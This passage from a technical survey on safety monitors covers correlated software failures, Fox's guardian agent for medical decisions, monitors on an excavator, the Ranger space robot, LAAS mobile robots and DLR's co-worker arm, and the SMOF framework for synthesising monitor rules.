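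The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared failures came from similar mistakes in reasoning. For instance, several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds.

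The published counts also show how well one program would have checked another. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13, so the second program would have missed about 1 in 54 of the first one's failures. If the failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in the million.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. A difficult input has a high θ. The probability that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

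(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of a joint failure if the programs fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than that. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each program fails on a difficult input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 input in 10,000, whereas independent failures would coincide on only 1 in 1,000,000.

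Critics, among them Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of diverse programming, objected that the experiment did not follow the method properly. They argued that experienced developers with a better specification, strict rules for keeping teams apart and more thorough testing would have avoided many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that the programs fail independently, and had never concluded that diversity was useless. Their data showed a substantial gain from diversity, though far less than independent failures would have given. The average group of three programs, deciding by majority vote, failed about 19 times less often than the average single program.

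A more hopeful reply for ELEKTRA came from Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller in 1989. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are difficult for both methods, but it can be negative if inputs that are difficult for one are easy for the other. In the example above, if method B's difficult 1% of inputs do not overlap with method A's, the two programs never fail together. A safety bag could plausibly achieve this, because overlapping requests make routes harder to manage but don't make it harder to check whether a route has locked a particular set of points. Knight and Leveson's programs all performed the same task, so their failure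 rates don't apply to ELEKTRA. But their experiment does show that engineers need evidence of independence beyond the use of separate teams.

Different programs can also fail together because they receive the same wrong information. An interlocking relies on "application data" that describe the station's tracks and routes, and Busard and colleagues report that people prepare these data by hand. If the data omit a conflict between two routes and both channels use them, neither channel will detect the danger. When Busard and colleagues checked the data for Namêche with a model of the station, they avoided this problem by writing 139 safety properties from the track layout rather than from the application data. They then put deliberate errors into the data, and the check found them, including a wrong lock that let points move under a train.

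A track circuit that reported an empty section while a train stood on it would also give both channels false data. Railway engineers reduce this risk by designing the circuit so that a loss of current, for example from a broken wire, registers as a train. The safety channel can be simple partly because its measurements come from equipment that usually fails in the safe direction.

### The guardian agent

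The guardian agent comes from medicine, where the monitored software helps to choose a treatment and the hazard is that the treatment does harm. John Fox, a cognitive scientist who led a laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, developed the idea with Subrata Das in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). In *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fox traces the work to an early 1990s project called Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED). It aimed to design software agents that could make decisions and carry out plans at least as reliably as people. An agent here is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and pursues goals.

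*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) describes how such an agent reaches a medical decision. The agent begins with beliefs, for instance that a patient, Joan Smith, is losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason. These beliefs lead to a goal, finding the cause, and the goal leads to a set of options, the possible diagnoses. The agent weighs the arguments for each option and commits to one, along with the reasons for it. The same steps can then select a treatment. Each stage is an explicit statement that another program can examine before anyone acts on it.

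A checker is useful even when the program it checks has no programming errors. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, warn that a system working as intended can still give bad advice, for example to a patient with an unusual combination of conditions. In Fox and Das's design, the guardian is a separate agent that holds general safety knowledge written in logic and watches the agent that makes the medical decisions.

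A drug treatment shows what makes this knowledge general. Suppose a cancer patient is receiving cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. The patient develops an infection, and the decision software recommends gentamicin, an antibiotic that is effective against the bacteria but can also damage the kidneys. Each drug is a reasonable treatment for its own condition. The guardian could hold the following rule, in which a and b are treatments and h is a harm:

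current(a) ∧ proposed(b) ∧ can_cause(a, h) ∧ can_cause(b, h) → hazard(b, h).

Under this rule, a proposed treatment is hazardous if it can cause the same harm as a current one. The guardian finds cisplatin listed as a current treatment in the patient's record and gentamicin proposed in the recommendation. Its medical knowledge links both drugs to kidney damage. All four conditions hold, so it concludes that gentamicin is a hazard for this patient and objects before a doctor prescribes it.

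The rule doesn't mention any drug, so it would also detect the danger of combining two sedatives that can both suppress breathing, as long as the guardian has the facts about them. The rules in a safety bag, by contrast, concern signals, points and routes, so engineers would have to write new ones for a different kind of machine.

Choosing the intervention is harder in medicine than on a railway. An interlocking can leave a signal at red, but a patient with a serious infection may die without an antibiotic. Fox and Thomson propose "guardian" functions that can intervene when a decision seems inappropriate or when nobody has acted on a clinical hazard. Rushby's kernel cannot prevent the second kind of fault, a fault of omission.

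In Modgil and Fox's *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, a later version of the guardian weighs its objections to a treatment against the reasons for it, exchanging arguments with the other medical agents to reach a safe plan. In the cisplatin example, the treating agent might respond by proposing an antibiotic that spares the kidneys. If laboratory tests showed that only gentamicin would work, it could argue for accepting the risk and monitoring the patient's kidneys closely. This preserves more of the useful treatment than a fixed veto would, but it makes safety depend on judging the strength of arguments, which is much harder to verify than a rule about locked points.

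The guardian's knowledge is also less complete than a safety bag's. A station has a fixed number of tracks, so engineers can list every pair of conflicting routes. Fox and Thomson acknowledge that nobody can prove a computer's medical knowledge complete or objectively correct, because it represents current professional opinion, which changes. If the guardian and the decision software take their drug facts from the same reference work, both will miss any interaction it omits.

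### Readable rules and their adoption

In both ELEKTRA and the guardian agent, the artificial intelligence was in the checker, and it was of a kind that people could read. A signalling engineer could examine the rule about locked points and object to it, and a pharmacist could do the same with the rule about shared harms. People could therefore inspect the checker's rules, even though using artificial intelligence there may seem to contradict the principle that a monitor should be simpler than the function it checks. The 2000 standard's entry on correcting faults with artificial intelligence mentions a similar advantage, that developers can derive rules directly from a specification and check them against it.

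Readable rules make a checker easier to trust, but only up to a point. An expert who reads 200 rules can find a wrong one more easily than a missing one. Rules that are each sensible alone can also block a safe command when combined. The program that applies the rules needs verification too, because an error in it could disable all of them.

Wyatt (2022), in *Recollections of John Fox*, notes that Fox's approach differed from the data-based methods that have since become dominant, but anticipated later concerns about interpretability and safety. Fox's group also developed PROforma, a language for writing medical guidelines that a computer can carry out. Wyatt counts 16 published studies, some of them randomised trials, in which PROforma systems brought clinical benefits. These studies support using rules for medical decisions, but they do not measure how many harmful decisions a guardian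 would prevent or how many good ones it would interrupt.

Fox told MIRI that efforts to make commercial systems "carry out active safety management" had won too little support, because suppliers concentrated on winning and keeping customers. Railway suppliers had to meet strict safety requirements before an interlocking could control trains, but in 2003 Fox and Thomson found no generally accepted safety standards for medical decision software. Fox came to believe that such software would need regulation like that of the pharmaceutical industry.

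## Safety managers, checkers and emergency layers on four robots

A robot arm can take up countless positions, whereas the points controlled by a railway interlocking have only two and sit on fixed track. People may also walk up to the arm at any time. Its monitor needs data on where the arm is, what is near it and how soon it can stop. Between 2000 and 2011, engineers published monitor designs for an excavator, a space robot, mobile robots that plan their own tasks, and an industrial arm that works beside people. The monitors got their data in quite different ways.

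### The excavator's safety manager

Researchers at Lancaster University in England automated the digging arm of an excavator called LUCIE, then decided to automate its tracks too, which meant the machine could drive into people as well as hit them with its bucket. They used the points where a person would intervene after a failure as a guide for dividing the control software into modules. They treated the safety manager as separate from these modules.

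In *Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality*, Seward, Pace and colleagues describe the safety manager as an autonomous module responsible for all aspects of operational safety and central to the control system. They worked out its requirements through a hazard analysis, in which they modelled the system, defined the hazards and then analysed them.

Pace and Seward made safety part of a hybrid control architecture, which combines slow, deliberate planning with fast reactions, so the system can handle dangers at different levels of control. For example, a manager with access to every level could reject a route along the edge of a trench before the machine sets off, suspend digging when somebody walks up, and cut the hydraulic power if a valve sticks. A monitor connected only to the power supply would have to cut the power in all three cases. But the manager is harder to verify,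 because engineers have to examine what it does at each level.

Sensors in the joints of an excavator's arm can locate the bucket but not a bystander or a buried gas pipe, and information about the surroundings is less certain. Seward, Agate and Pace later addressed this problem with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is unknown. The machine assigns a probability to each possible situation and updates them with each new observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which weighs the value of the work against possible harm.

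A simplified version with a single decision shows the effect. Let p be the probability that a person is within reach of the bucket. Suppose that another scoop is worth 1 unit if nobody is there, that hitting a person costs 1,000 units, and that stopping costs 5. The expected utility of digging is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p.

The excavator stops when this is below −5, which happens when p is above about 0.006. If the designers set the penalty for hitting a person at only 100 units, the excavator continues until p is above about 0.06, ten times the risk. In a limited set of simulations, Seward and colleagues found that their techniques could produce either "safety conscious" or "task achieving" behaviour.

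This method makes the balance between work and safety explicit, so people can debate the numbers. A fixed rule such as "stop if anything is within 5 metres" leaves that balance implicit in the choice of distance. But the calculation protects a person only if p is realistic. If the sensors fail to detect someone and p stays close to zero, the excavator keeps digging even if the designers have assigned a very high penalty to injury.

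### Ranger's autonomous safety system

The University of Maryland built Ranger to service satellites such as the Hubble Space Telescope. The robot has two arms for handling equipment, a third that carries a stereo camera, and a leg that anchors it in place. Each arm is about 2 metres long and can move its tool at more than 8 metres per second. The team designed the safety system for a flight in the Space Shuttle's payload bay, but Ranger became a test robot on Earth instead.

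Operators on the ground would have controlled Ranger through a link with a delay of 2 to 7 seconds. *An Autonomous Software Safety System for a Dexterous Space Robot* (Akin, Atkins and colleagues, 2004) gives this delay as one reason for an automatic safety system, along with slow human reactions and the complexity of the robot and its workspace. Even at the safety limit of 20 centimetres per second, an arm would travel 40 centimetres during the shortest delay, and the team allowed the arms to come within 30 centimetres of the shuttle.

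The team identified three hazards:

- The robot could damage the shuttle or stop it from returning safely, for instance by blocking the payload bay doors.
- It could release a loose object, which might hit the shuttle or become orbital debris.
- It could break a part, such as a bolt, by applying too much force.

All three can happen only if a motor moves, so the safe state is one in which no motor can move. The team also reduced the many possible causes to two: a command the robot should not carry out, and motion that nobody commanded. An operator's mistake leads to the first, and a broken sensor to the second.

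Two onboard computers run the safety checks. One also controls the arms, while the other is mainly a safety monitor. Each tells the small computers that control the joints to be in the state "running", "halt" or "safe". If the commands differ, the joint computer follows the safer one, so a joint still goes to "safe" on the monitor's command if a fault makes the arm-control computer send "running". In the "safe" state, three separate mechanisms prevent the motor from moving, and any one of them is enough.

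With this arrangement, the robot continues into danger only if both computers miss the hazard, but a false alarm from either one stops it. Suppose each computer misses 1 hazard in 100 and raises a false alarm in 1 in 100 safe operations. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 hazard in 10,000 but interrupt about 2 safe operations in 100.

#### Checking the motion instead of the command

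Ranger's safety system examines only the robot's measured behaviour, unlike Ammann's traffic light kernel, which examines each command before carrying it out. The Ranger team decided that predicting the result of every command would take too much computing time from controlling the arms and would add complicated software that they would have to verify. They also kept the ground equipment out of all safety decisions. The robot cannot distinguish a broken hand controller from a malicious operator, so the onboard checks have to work in either case.

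The checks compare the arm's position with the boundaries of its workspace and its speed with the limit. They also guard against excessive force and the release of untethered objects. The system reacts only after a dangerous motion has begun, so the arm needs room to stop.

The team calculated that the system takes at most 0.03 seconds to react. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 0.6 centimetres in that time, but a faulty motor may also accelerate. Ranger's joints can accelerate at 900 degrees per second squared, or about 31 metres per second squared at the end of a straight 2-metre arm. As a rough estimate for one joint, the tip could therefore speed up from 0.2 to 1.1 metres per second in 0.03 seconds and travel about 2 centimetres.

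Most of the 30-centimetre margin therefore allows for the arm's drift after the power goes off, since the arms have no brakes. The leg has brakes, and the team let it come within 2.5 centimetres of the shuttle, at up to 12 centimetres per second. The margins and speed limits reduce availability, because the arms have to work at less than a fortieth of their top speed and keep away from some of the objects around them.

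#### Independence through different sensors

Each joint has three position sensors that use different technologies, and the two safety computers read different ones. If one sensor fails, the computer that doesn't read it still has a correct position. The team knew about the dispute over Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and based their case for independence mainly on the two computers using different data. They considered the data different enough that simultaneous failures were not a credible risk.

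That argument is good for broken sensors but weaker for programming mistakes, because the team developed only the position check separately for the two computers and used identical software for the other three checks. If a programmer had confused degrees with radians in the speed check, for example, both computers would have the same error, even with different sensors. To guard against such mistakes, the team used a formal development process with extensive testing and inspection of all the safety-critical code. NASA certified the system, the first of its kind to pass under the agency's rules for computers that control hazardous payloads.

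#### Three runaways

By 2004 the arms had worked for more than 250 hours in the laboratory, and one arm and the leg for more than 40 hours underwater, where buoyancy imitates weightlessness. The operators ranged from the robot's designers to small children, who often triggered the safety system by driving the arms carelessly. The team recorded three "runaways", their name for motion that nobody had commanded:

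| What went wrong | Why the safety system did not prevent the motion |
|---|---|
| A joint's position sensor was damaged | An operator had disabled a safety check during development, which the flight software would not allow |
| A mistake in the specification set the wrong limits on an input, so the hand controller produced a large movement | The arm was away from the workspace boundaries, where the system does not intervene |
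| A poor power supply kept a joint computer from starting, so it could not stop its motors | The development version lacked the working power units that would have cut the power within 0.03 seconds |

The first and third runaways happened with part of the protection missing, so they mainly show how much the design depended on that part. The second shows the system's narrow purpose, which was to prevent three specific hazards while tolerating other unwanted movements. Even if none of the three is counted as a failure of the flight version, 250 hours are too few to establish a low failure rate. With no failures, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 80 hours.

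Ranger's position check compares direct sensor measurements of the arm with boundaries from a stored model of the payload bay. In the model, the team separated objects that could survive the robot's hardest impact from those that could not. This works because engineers know where everything in the bay is before launch. Because the sensors do not measure the shuttle, the check would not detect an object that came loose and drifted into the workspace.

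### The request and resource checker

A person controlled Ranger. Autonomous robots also need software that decides what to do, and this software can issue requests that are each reasonable but dangerous in combination. Py and Ingrand worked on this problem at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. The robots' software had a decision level, which made plans, and a functional level, whose modules each controlled something such as the wheels or a camera. The request and resource checker (R2C) was the main part of an execution control level between the two.

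The checker's rules describe which states of the robot are acceptable or required, including when a module may receive a certain request and how modules may use shared resources. Engineers write these rules in a language called ExoGEN. Consider a rover that takes pictures, which come out blurred if the rover moves. Let p mean "the camera is taking a picture", m "the rover is moving" and r "the camera is ready". In ordinary logic, two suitable constraints are

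¬(p ∧ m) and p → r.

The first forbids taking a picture while moving. The second allows a picture only if the camera is ready.

The robot could evaluate every constraint again for each new request, but this might take too long when there are many. A program therefore compiles them in advance into a structure similar to an ordered binary decision diagram. Such a diagram asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same result. For the two constraints above, it has three questions:

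| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the camera taking a picture? | Go to question 2 | Allowed |
| 2. Is the rover moving? | Forbidden | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Is the camera ready? | Allowed | Forbidden |

Suppose the planner requests a picture while the rover is driving to a rock. The checker evaluates the state that would result from passing the request on. The camera would be taking a picture while the rover is moving, so the answers to the first two questions are yes and the state is forbidden. The checker can block the request and let the rover keep driving, or interrupt the drive so that the camera can work. If the planner repeats the request after the rover has stopped and the camera is ready, the checker follows the diagram to "allowed" and passes the request to the camera module.

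The diagram gives the checker a predictable response time. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations, but the checker never needs more than 30 tests to follow the diagram to an answer. Some sets of constraints produce very large diagrams, but engineers discover this when they compile the constraints, before the robot starts work.

The execution control level is meant to protect the robot from faulty commands from the decision level. The checker can catch only errors that break a written constraint.

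The checker also needs an accurate record of what the robot is doing. In the example, it uses the wheel module's state to determine whether the rover is moving. If that module reports that it has finished while the wheels are still turning, the checker records m as false and allows the picture. A blurred picture does little harm, but the same error could be serious for a constraint such as "never extend the drill while moving". ELEKTRA's safety channel depended on track circuits in a similar way, but those usually fail in the safe direction, whereas a software module does so only if its developers build that in.

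### The co-worker's emergency layer

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a robot arm for work in which the arm and people might touch each other, whereas Ranger was not allowed to touch the shuttle. In *Towards the Robotic Co-Worker*, Haddadin, Suppa and colleagues (2011) used the arm for bin picking, in which a robot takes loose parts out of a container. A time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by how long its light takes to return, helped the robot recognise the parts.

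The protection that DLR describes is spread over more than one component, although Ferreira and colleagues cite this robot for the term "emergency layer". In *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments*, Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues write that a robot must be able to react to unforeseen events in real time at practically every level of its software, from the control of physical contact to the planning of movements.

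#### Detecting contact

Every joint of the arm has a sensor for torque, or turning force, as Albu-Schäffer, Haddadin and colleagues, in *The DLR lightweight robot*, explain. These sensors make it possible to detect contact anywhere on the arm. A model of the arm predicts the torque that each joint needs for its current position and movement. A difference between the measured and predicted torques indicates that something is pushing on the arm:

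external torque = measured torque − predicted torque.

Suppose a joint should need 20 newton-metres to hold the arm still, but the sensor measures 26. Something is adding the other 6. If it is a contact 0.6 metres from the joint, the force is 6 / 0.6 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a 1-kilogram object.

In the same example, a false alarm can arise if the robot picks up a 1-kilogram part that the model does not include, because the joint registers nearly the same difference as it would for a person's push. The designers have to include the robot's load in the model and set the contact threshold above the model's remaining errors. A higher threshold reduces needless reactions but allows more force on a person before the robot reacts.

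#### Reacting to contact and to people nearby

Besides making an emergency stop, the robot can switch to a mode in which the motors only support the arm's own weight, so a trapped person can push the arm away by pressing anywhere along its length. It can also reverse and withdraw, or keep the contact force below a set limit. Like Simplex, which switches to a backup controller, this design can change how the machine is controlled instead of just stopping it.

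The robot can also react before contact. A DLR presentation on the project (2009) covered tracking people with time-of-flight sensing, observing the workspace and changing the arm's path during a movement. Haddadin and colleagues made the robot's behaviour depend on its state, with strategies for interacting safely with a person during a task. For example, an arm can slow down when somebody comes close and speed up again after they leave.

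These two forms of protection use different measurements, so they are partly independent. If a container hides a person's hand from the camera, the robot may not slow down, but the torque sensors can detect the contact, so the robot can still limit the harm.

A robot can use contact as a warning only when the first touch is harmless. If the moving part of a light arm behaves like a 4-kilogram mass travelling at 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 4 × 1², or 2 joules. A 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres per second has 75,000 joules, so it has to detect a pedestrian from a distance.

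Albu-Schäffer and colleagues ran crash tests with the robot at standardised testing facilities to find out which impacts are tolerable. They believed these were the first systematic experiments on the injuries a robot could cause by colliding with a person. Engineers can use such results to set limits on speed and force. The tests measure the harm from an impact, not how often the robot would fail to notice a person. The bin-picking prototype gives evidence that the parts can work together on a realistic task, as Haddadin and colleagues set out to demonstrate.

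### Comparing the four

LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* criticises earlier monitors because engineers typically chose the safety rules ad hoc and because they considered very few interventions, such as cutting the power permanently. The second criticism applies to Ranger more than the first does. Ranger's main response is to disable the motors, but its distance and speed limits came from a detailed analysis of what a runaway arm could do. DLR's arm can intervene in many more ways. LAAS-CNRS developed SMOF, a method for deriving safety rules from a hazard analysis, to address both problems.

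Direct measurements were most important in Ranger and the co-worker. Ranger's joint sensors measured the position of its arms, and the co-worker's torque sensors indicated contact. To interpret these measurements, Ranger still needed a model of the payload bay, and the co-worker needed one of its own arm and load. The checker relied on the reported states of software modules, which gave it only indirect information about the physical machine. The later work on the excavator used probabilities instead of definite measurements.

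The co-worker's detection of people before contact is the clearest exception to the use of direct measurements. A time-of-flight camera measures distances, but software must decide which of them belong to a person. A mistake here affects the robot's behaviour as a learned component's mistake would, although the torque sensors give it a second chance to react.

| Robot and monitor | Position in the control chain | Available interventions | Source of the state estimate |
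|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator: safety manager | Separate module at the centre of the architecture | Responses at several levels of control | Observations of the machine and its surroundings; in later work, probabilities based on them |
| Ranger: autonomous safety system | Two onboard computers, one of which also controls the arms | Halt the joints; disable the motors and cut their power | Joint sensors, compared with a stored model of the payload bay |
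| Mobile robots: request and resource checker | Between the planner and the functional modules | Block a request; interrupt a running task | Reported states of the modules |
| DLR co-worker: emergency layer | Spread over several levels of the control software | Stop; yield to a push; withdraw; limit the force; change the path | Joint torques, compared with a model of the arm; time-of-flight sensing for people nearby |

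## SMOF: deriving a monitor's rules from a hazard analysis

Ranger's engineers worked out their robot's limits by hand. SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework from LAAS, turns this work into a general procedure for robots and automates part of it. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) described an early version, and *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet, Waeselynck and others, 2018) presented the complete framework. Engineers use it early in a design, when they can still add a sensor or a brake. The monitor is separate from the control software and has its own sensors, computer and means of intervening.

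### From a hazard to a safety property

SMOF starts with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML. Engineers draw each of the robot's tasks as a sequence of messages and conditions, using UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing software. They then combine each element with guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than", and ask what would happen if the task deviated in that way.

Masson applied the method to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of airport runway lights at night. The robot's task begins when an operator loads a map. Combining "load map" with "other than" gives the deviation "the operator loads the wrong map", which could send the robot through a prohibited zone. The resulting recommendation is to mark the zones so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and to have the monitor check the robot's distance from them.

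The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 deviations. Of the 226 that the analysts interpreted, 97 could cause harm, and these amounted to ten hazards. Operating rules deal with five of the hazards, the robot's mechanical structure with one, and the monitor with the other four.

Some hazards have to be restated before a monitor can detect them. One was that nobody could get the robot off the runway for an emergency landing. The first plan was for the robot to drive itself away, but engineers would have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and motors for this. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator can't see the robot in the dark, so it regularly transmits its position. The safety property became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational", which the monitor can check from the robot's speed and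 the time since contact was lost.

### Warning states and a braking rule

SMOF divides the states that a monitor can distinguish into three kinds. A catastrophic state breaks the safety property, and the method assumes that the resulting harm is immediate and irreversible. A warning state is one step away from a catastrophic state, and all other states are safe. Engineers choose a margin wide enough that the machine can't go from a safe state to a catastrophic one without passing through a warning state, where the monitor can intervene. In an example by Machin and colleagues, harm is inevitable above 3 metres per second, so the monitor applies the emergency brake above 2.

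The factory robot's braking rule can take the same form. If the obstacle is stationary, its distance d must exceed the robot's stopping distance:

d > v²/(2a) + vt.

The robot, moving at a speed v = 1.5 m/s with deceleration a = 1 m/s² and reaction time t = 0.2 s, needs 1.125 + 0.3 = 1.425 metres to stop.

SMOF's rules compare observations with fixed thresholds, but this distance changes with speed. A small calculation solves the problem by combining the measurements into a single number, the spare distance:

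s = d − v²/(2a) − vt.

The property is now s > 0 at any speed. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the three kinds of state are:

| State | Spare distance s | Distance d at 1.5 m/s | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.3 m or more | 1.725 m or more | Nothing |
| Warning | Between 0 and 0.3 m | Between 1.425 and 1.725 m | Brakes |
| Catastrophic | 0 or less | 1.425 m or less | Too late to guarantee a stop |

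Suppose the monitor reads the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.15 metres. Successive readings are 1.90, 1.75 and 1.60 metres, and the monitor brakes at the third. The robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes take hold and 1.125 metres while braking, so it stops 0.175 metres from the obstacle. With a margin of less than 0.15 metres, the robot could pass from a safe state to a catastrophic one between two readings. The remaining 0.15 metres allow for measurement errors.

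The robot must keep a greater distance from an obstacle that may move towards it. On the runway, Sterela allowed for a pedestrian walking at up to 5 kilometres per hour, or 1.39 metres per second. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at that speed would cover 2.36 metres in the 1.7 seconds the robot in this example takes to stop. This would raise the required distance, before adding a margin, from 1.425 to about 3.8 metres.

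### Interventions and two requirements

SMOF describes an intervention by its preconditions and its effect, which is to rule out some of the changes that could otherwise happen next. Braking, for example, rules out an increase in speed. Locking a robot's arm rules out extending it, and its precondition is that the arm is still folded. A precondition can also concern the previous state. Braking may work only if the robot has just entered the margin, because a robot already deep inside it may not have enough room to stop.

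Machin and colleagues distinguish inhibitions, which prevent a change, from actions, which cause one. Locking the wheels of a stationary robot is an inhibition, and applying the emergency brake is an action. Rushby's kernel works by withholding operations, so it offers only inhibitions.

A strategy assigns interventions to the warning states, and it has to meet two requirements. The first is safety, which means that the machine can never reach a catastrophic state. SMOF expresses this in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about a system's possible futures:

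AG ¬cata.

Here "cata" stands for "the state is catastrophic", A means "on every possible path" and G means "at every moment".

A monitor that never released the brakes would meet this requirement, so SMOF adds a second one, permissiveness. For every state x that is not catastrophic, the strategy must satisfy

AG EF x.

EF x means that at least one possible path eventually leads to x. Whatever has happened so far, the robot must still be able to reach every state that is not catastrophic. This permissiveness requirement saves engineers from listing the robot's tasks, on the assumption that a robot that can reach all these states can also do its work. Permissiveness does not guarantee availability, because the formula does not restrict how often the monitor intervenes. A permissive monitor could still stop the robot every few minutes.

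A weaker form, EF x, requires only that the robot can reach each state from its starting point. The braking rule is safe and meets this weaker requirement, but not the stronger one. After the robot has stopped 0.175 metres from a wall, its spare distance is also 0.175 metres, which is still within the margin, so the monitor keeps the brakes on and the robot can't back away.

Masson had the same difficulty with the airport robot's prohibited zones. The only available intervention was a full stop, which left the robot stuck near the zone until somebody moved it. Synthesis produced a strategy only after Masson switched to the weaker requirement.

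### The industrial robot

The framework's first industrial case was a mobile platform made by the German company Kuka, whose arm carries boxes of parts in a factory where people work. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, report that the hazard analysis produced 100 lines, each describing a deviation that could cause harm. The team derived 13 safety properties from these lines, and a monitor could handle seven of them.

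One property concerns collisions between the arm and a person. The robot avoids obstacles with a distance sensor that protects only its base, so an arm that sticks out could hit somebody while the base drives past. DLR's co-worker could react to contact with a person, whereas this monitor has to prevent the dangerous combination of speed and arm position. The arm must not extend beyond the base when the robot moves at a speed of V₀ or more. With three speed ranges and two arm positions, the model has six states:

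| Arm | Below the margin | Within the margin | V₀ or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded | Safe | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: lock the arm |
| Extended | Safe | Warning: brake | Catastrophic |

The state with a folded arm and a speed within the margin is a warning state because the robot could speed up and extend its arm in the same step.

The table also shows the strategy that Machin and colleagues chose. In each warning state, the monitor can brake, lock the arm, do both or do neither. With three warning states, there are 4³ = 64 possible strategies. The synthesis program builds strategies one warning state at a time and abandons a partial strategy when it can't lead to an acceptable result. It tests them with the model checker NuSMV, which examines every state the model can reach.

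The program found three strategies for this property. Machin and colleagues chose the one with the fewest states in which the robot can't remain. It has only one such state, the one in which the monitor brakes. They had already found this strategy by studying a diagram of the six states. This agreement supports the method, although the problem was small enough to solve by hand.

Masson shows why the monitor needs both interventions. The brakes can't stop a folded arm from extending while the robot is moving fast, so a monitor that could only brake would have to keep the robot below V₀ even with its arm folded. The arm lock removes this restriction, but each new intervention may require another actuator or more work to make an existing one reliable.

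The result also depends on how well the model describes the robot. If engineers leave out a physical constraint, the model includes movements that the real robot can't make. A strategy that is safe with these extra movements is also safe without them, but it may seem more permissive than it is because some of the paths in the model don't exist. A false constraint is more dangerous because the proof doesn't cover events that the constraint wrongly rules out, such as a collision with a moving obstacle that the model treats as fixed.

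Engineers model each safety property separately, so the resulting rules may conflict. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both could apply at once. SMOF therefore merges the models and checks them again, using a list of interventions that engineers consider incompatible. The strategies for the airport robot's four properties passed this check.

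### When no satisfactory rule exists

The Kuka robot can also carry boxes on its base, but they may slide off if it drives too fast, so it has a lower speed limit when loaded. When Machin and colleagues let the monitor use only the brakes, the program found no strategy. The monitor couldn't stop a box from being placed on the base while the robot was moving fast, so it would have had to enforce the lower limit even when the robot was empty.

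They then assumed that only the robot's own arm places boxes on the base, and added interventions that control its gripper. The program now found 32 strategies, but Machin and colleagues acknowledge that none covers a worker who breaks the rules and puts a box on the robot by hand.

In another case, the robot had to avoid tilting an open box so far that parts fell out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but couldn't stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. Masson describes two solutions. One was to allow tilting in the storage area, where the industrial partner considered falling parts less dangerous because they would not fall far. The other was to add a gripper lock, which preserved the original safety property.

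#### Lamps and people on a runway

The airport robot's hardest property was avoiding collisions. Its light sensor, mounted on an extension at the side of the platform, passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies*. The robot must therefore come very close to lamps while keeping its distance from people.

The platform's two lasers couldn't distinguish a lamp from a person, so a safe monitor would have kept the robot away from both. Masson describes a third laser, mounted higher on the extension, that solved this by detecting only tall obstacles. But the monitor could still intervene only by bringing the robot to a full stop, and a robot that stopped at every lamp couldn't do its job. The team therefore added an intervention that prevents the robot from steering towards the lamps. The monitor now stops the robot when a tall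 obstacle is close, but only restricts its steering when the obstacle is low. It intervenes continuously while the robot measures the lights, without interrupting the work.

Masson first modelled a single obstacle at one point, which gave 16 warning states. A more realistic model, which allowed several obstacles in the zones around the robot, had 94. With two interventions, there are 4⁹⁴ possible strategies, about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The thorough search couldn't finish in a realistic time, and a faster one ended after four minutes without a solution because it discards too many possibilities. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive. Engineers can therefore use SMOF to check a strategy even when the problem is too large for its search to find one.

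#### Masson's three remedies

When the synthesis fails, the program reports only that no strategy exists. Masson proposed three tools to help engineers find out why and change the design:

- A diagnosis tool takes a strategy that is safe but not permissive, lists the states that the robot can no longer reach, and identifies the interventions responsible.
- A template lets engineers specify which functions the robot needs. If it never has to drive fast, for instance, the strategy doesn't have to keep high speeds reachable.
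- A third tool would suggest new interventions by working out which changes the monitor needs to block. Engineers would then reject those they could not build. Masson developed the algorithms but did not implement this tool.

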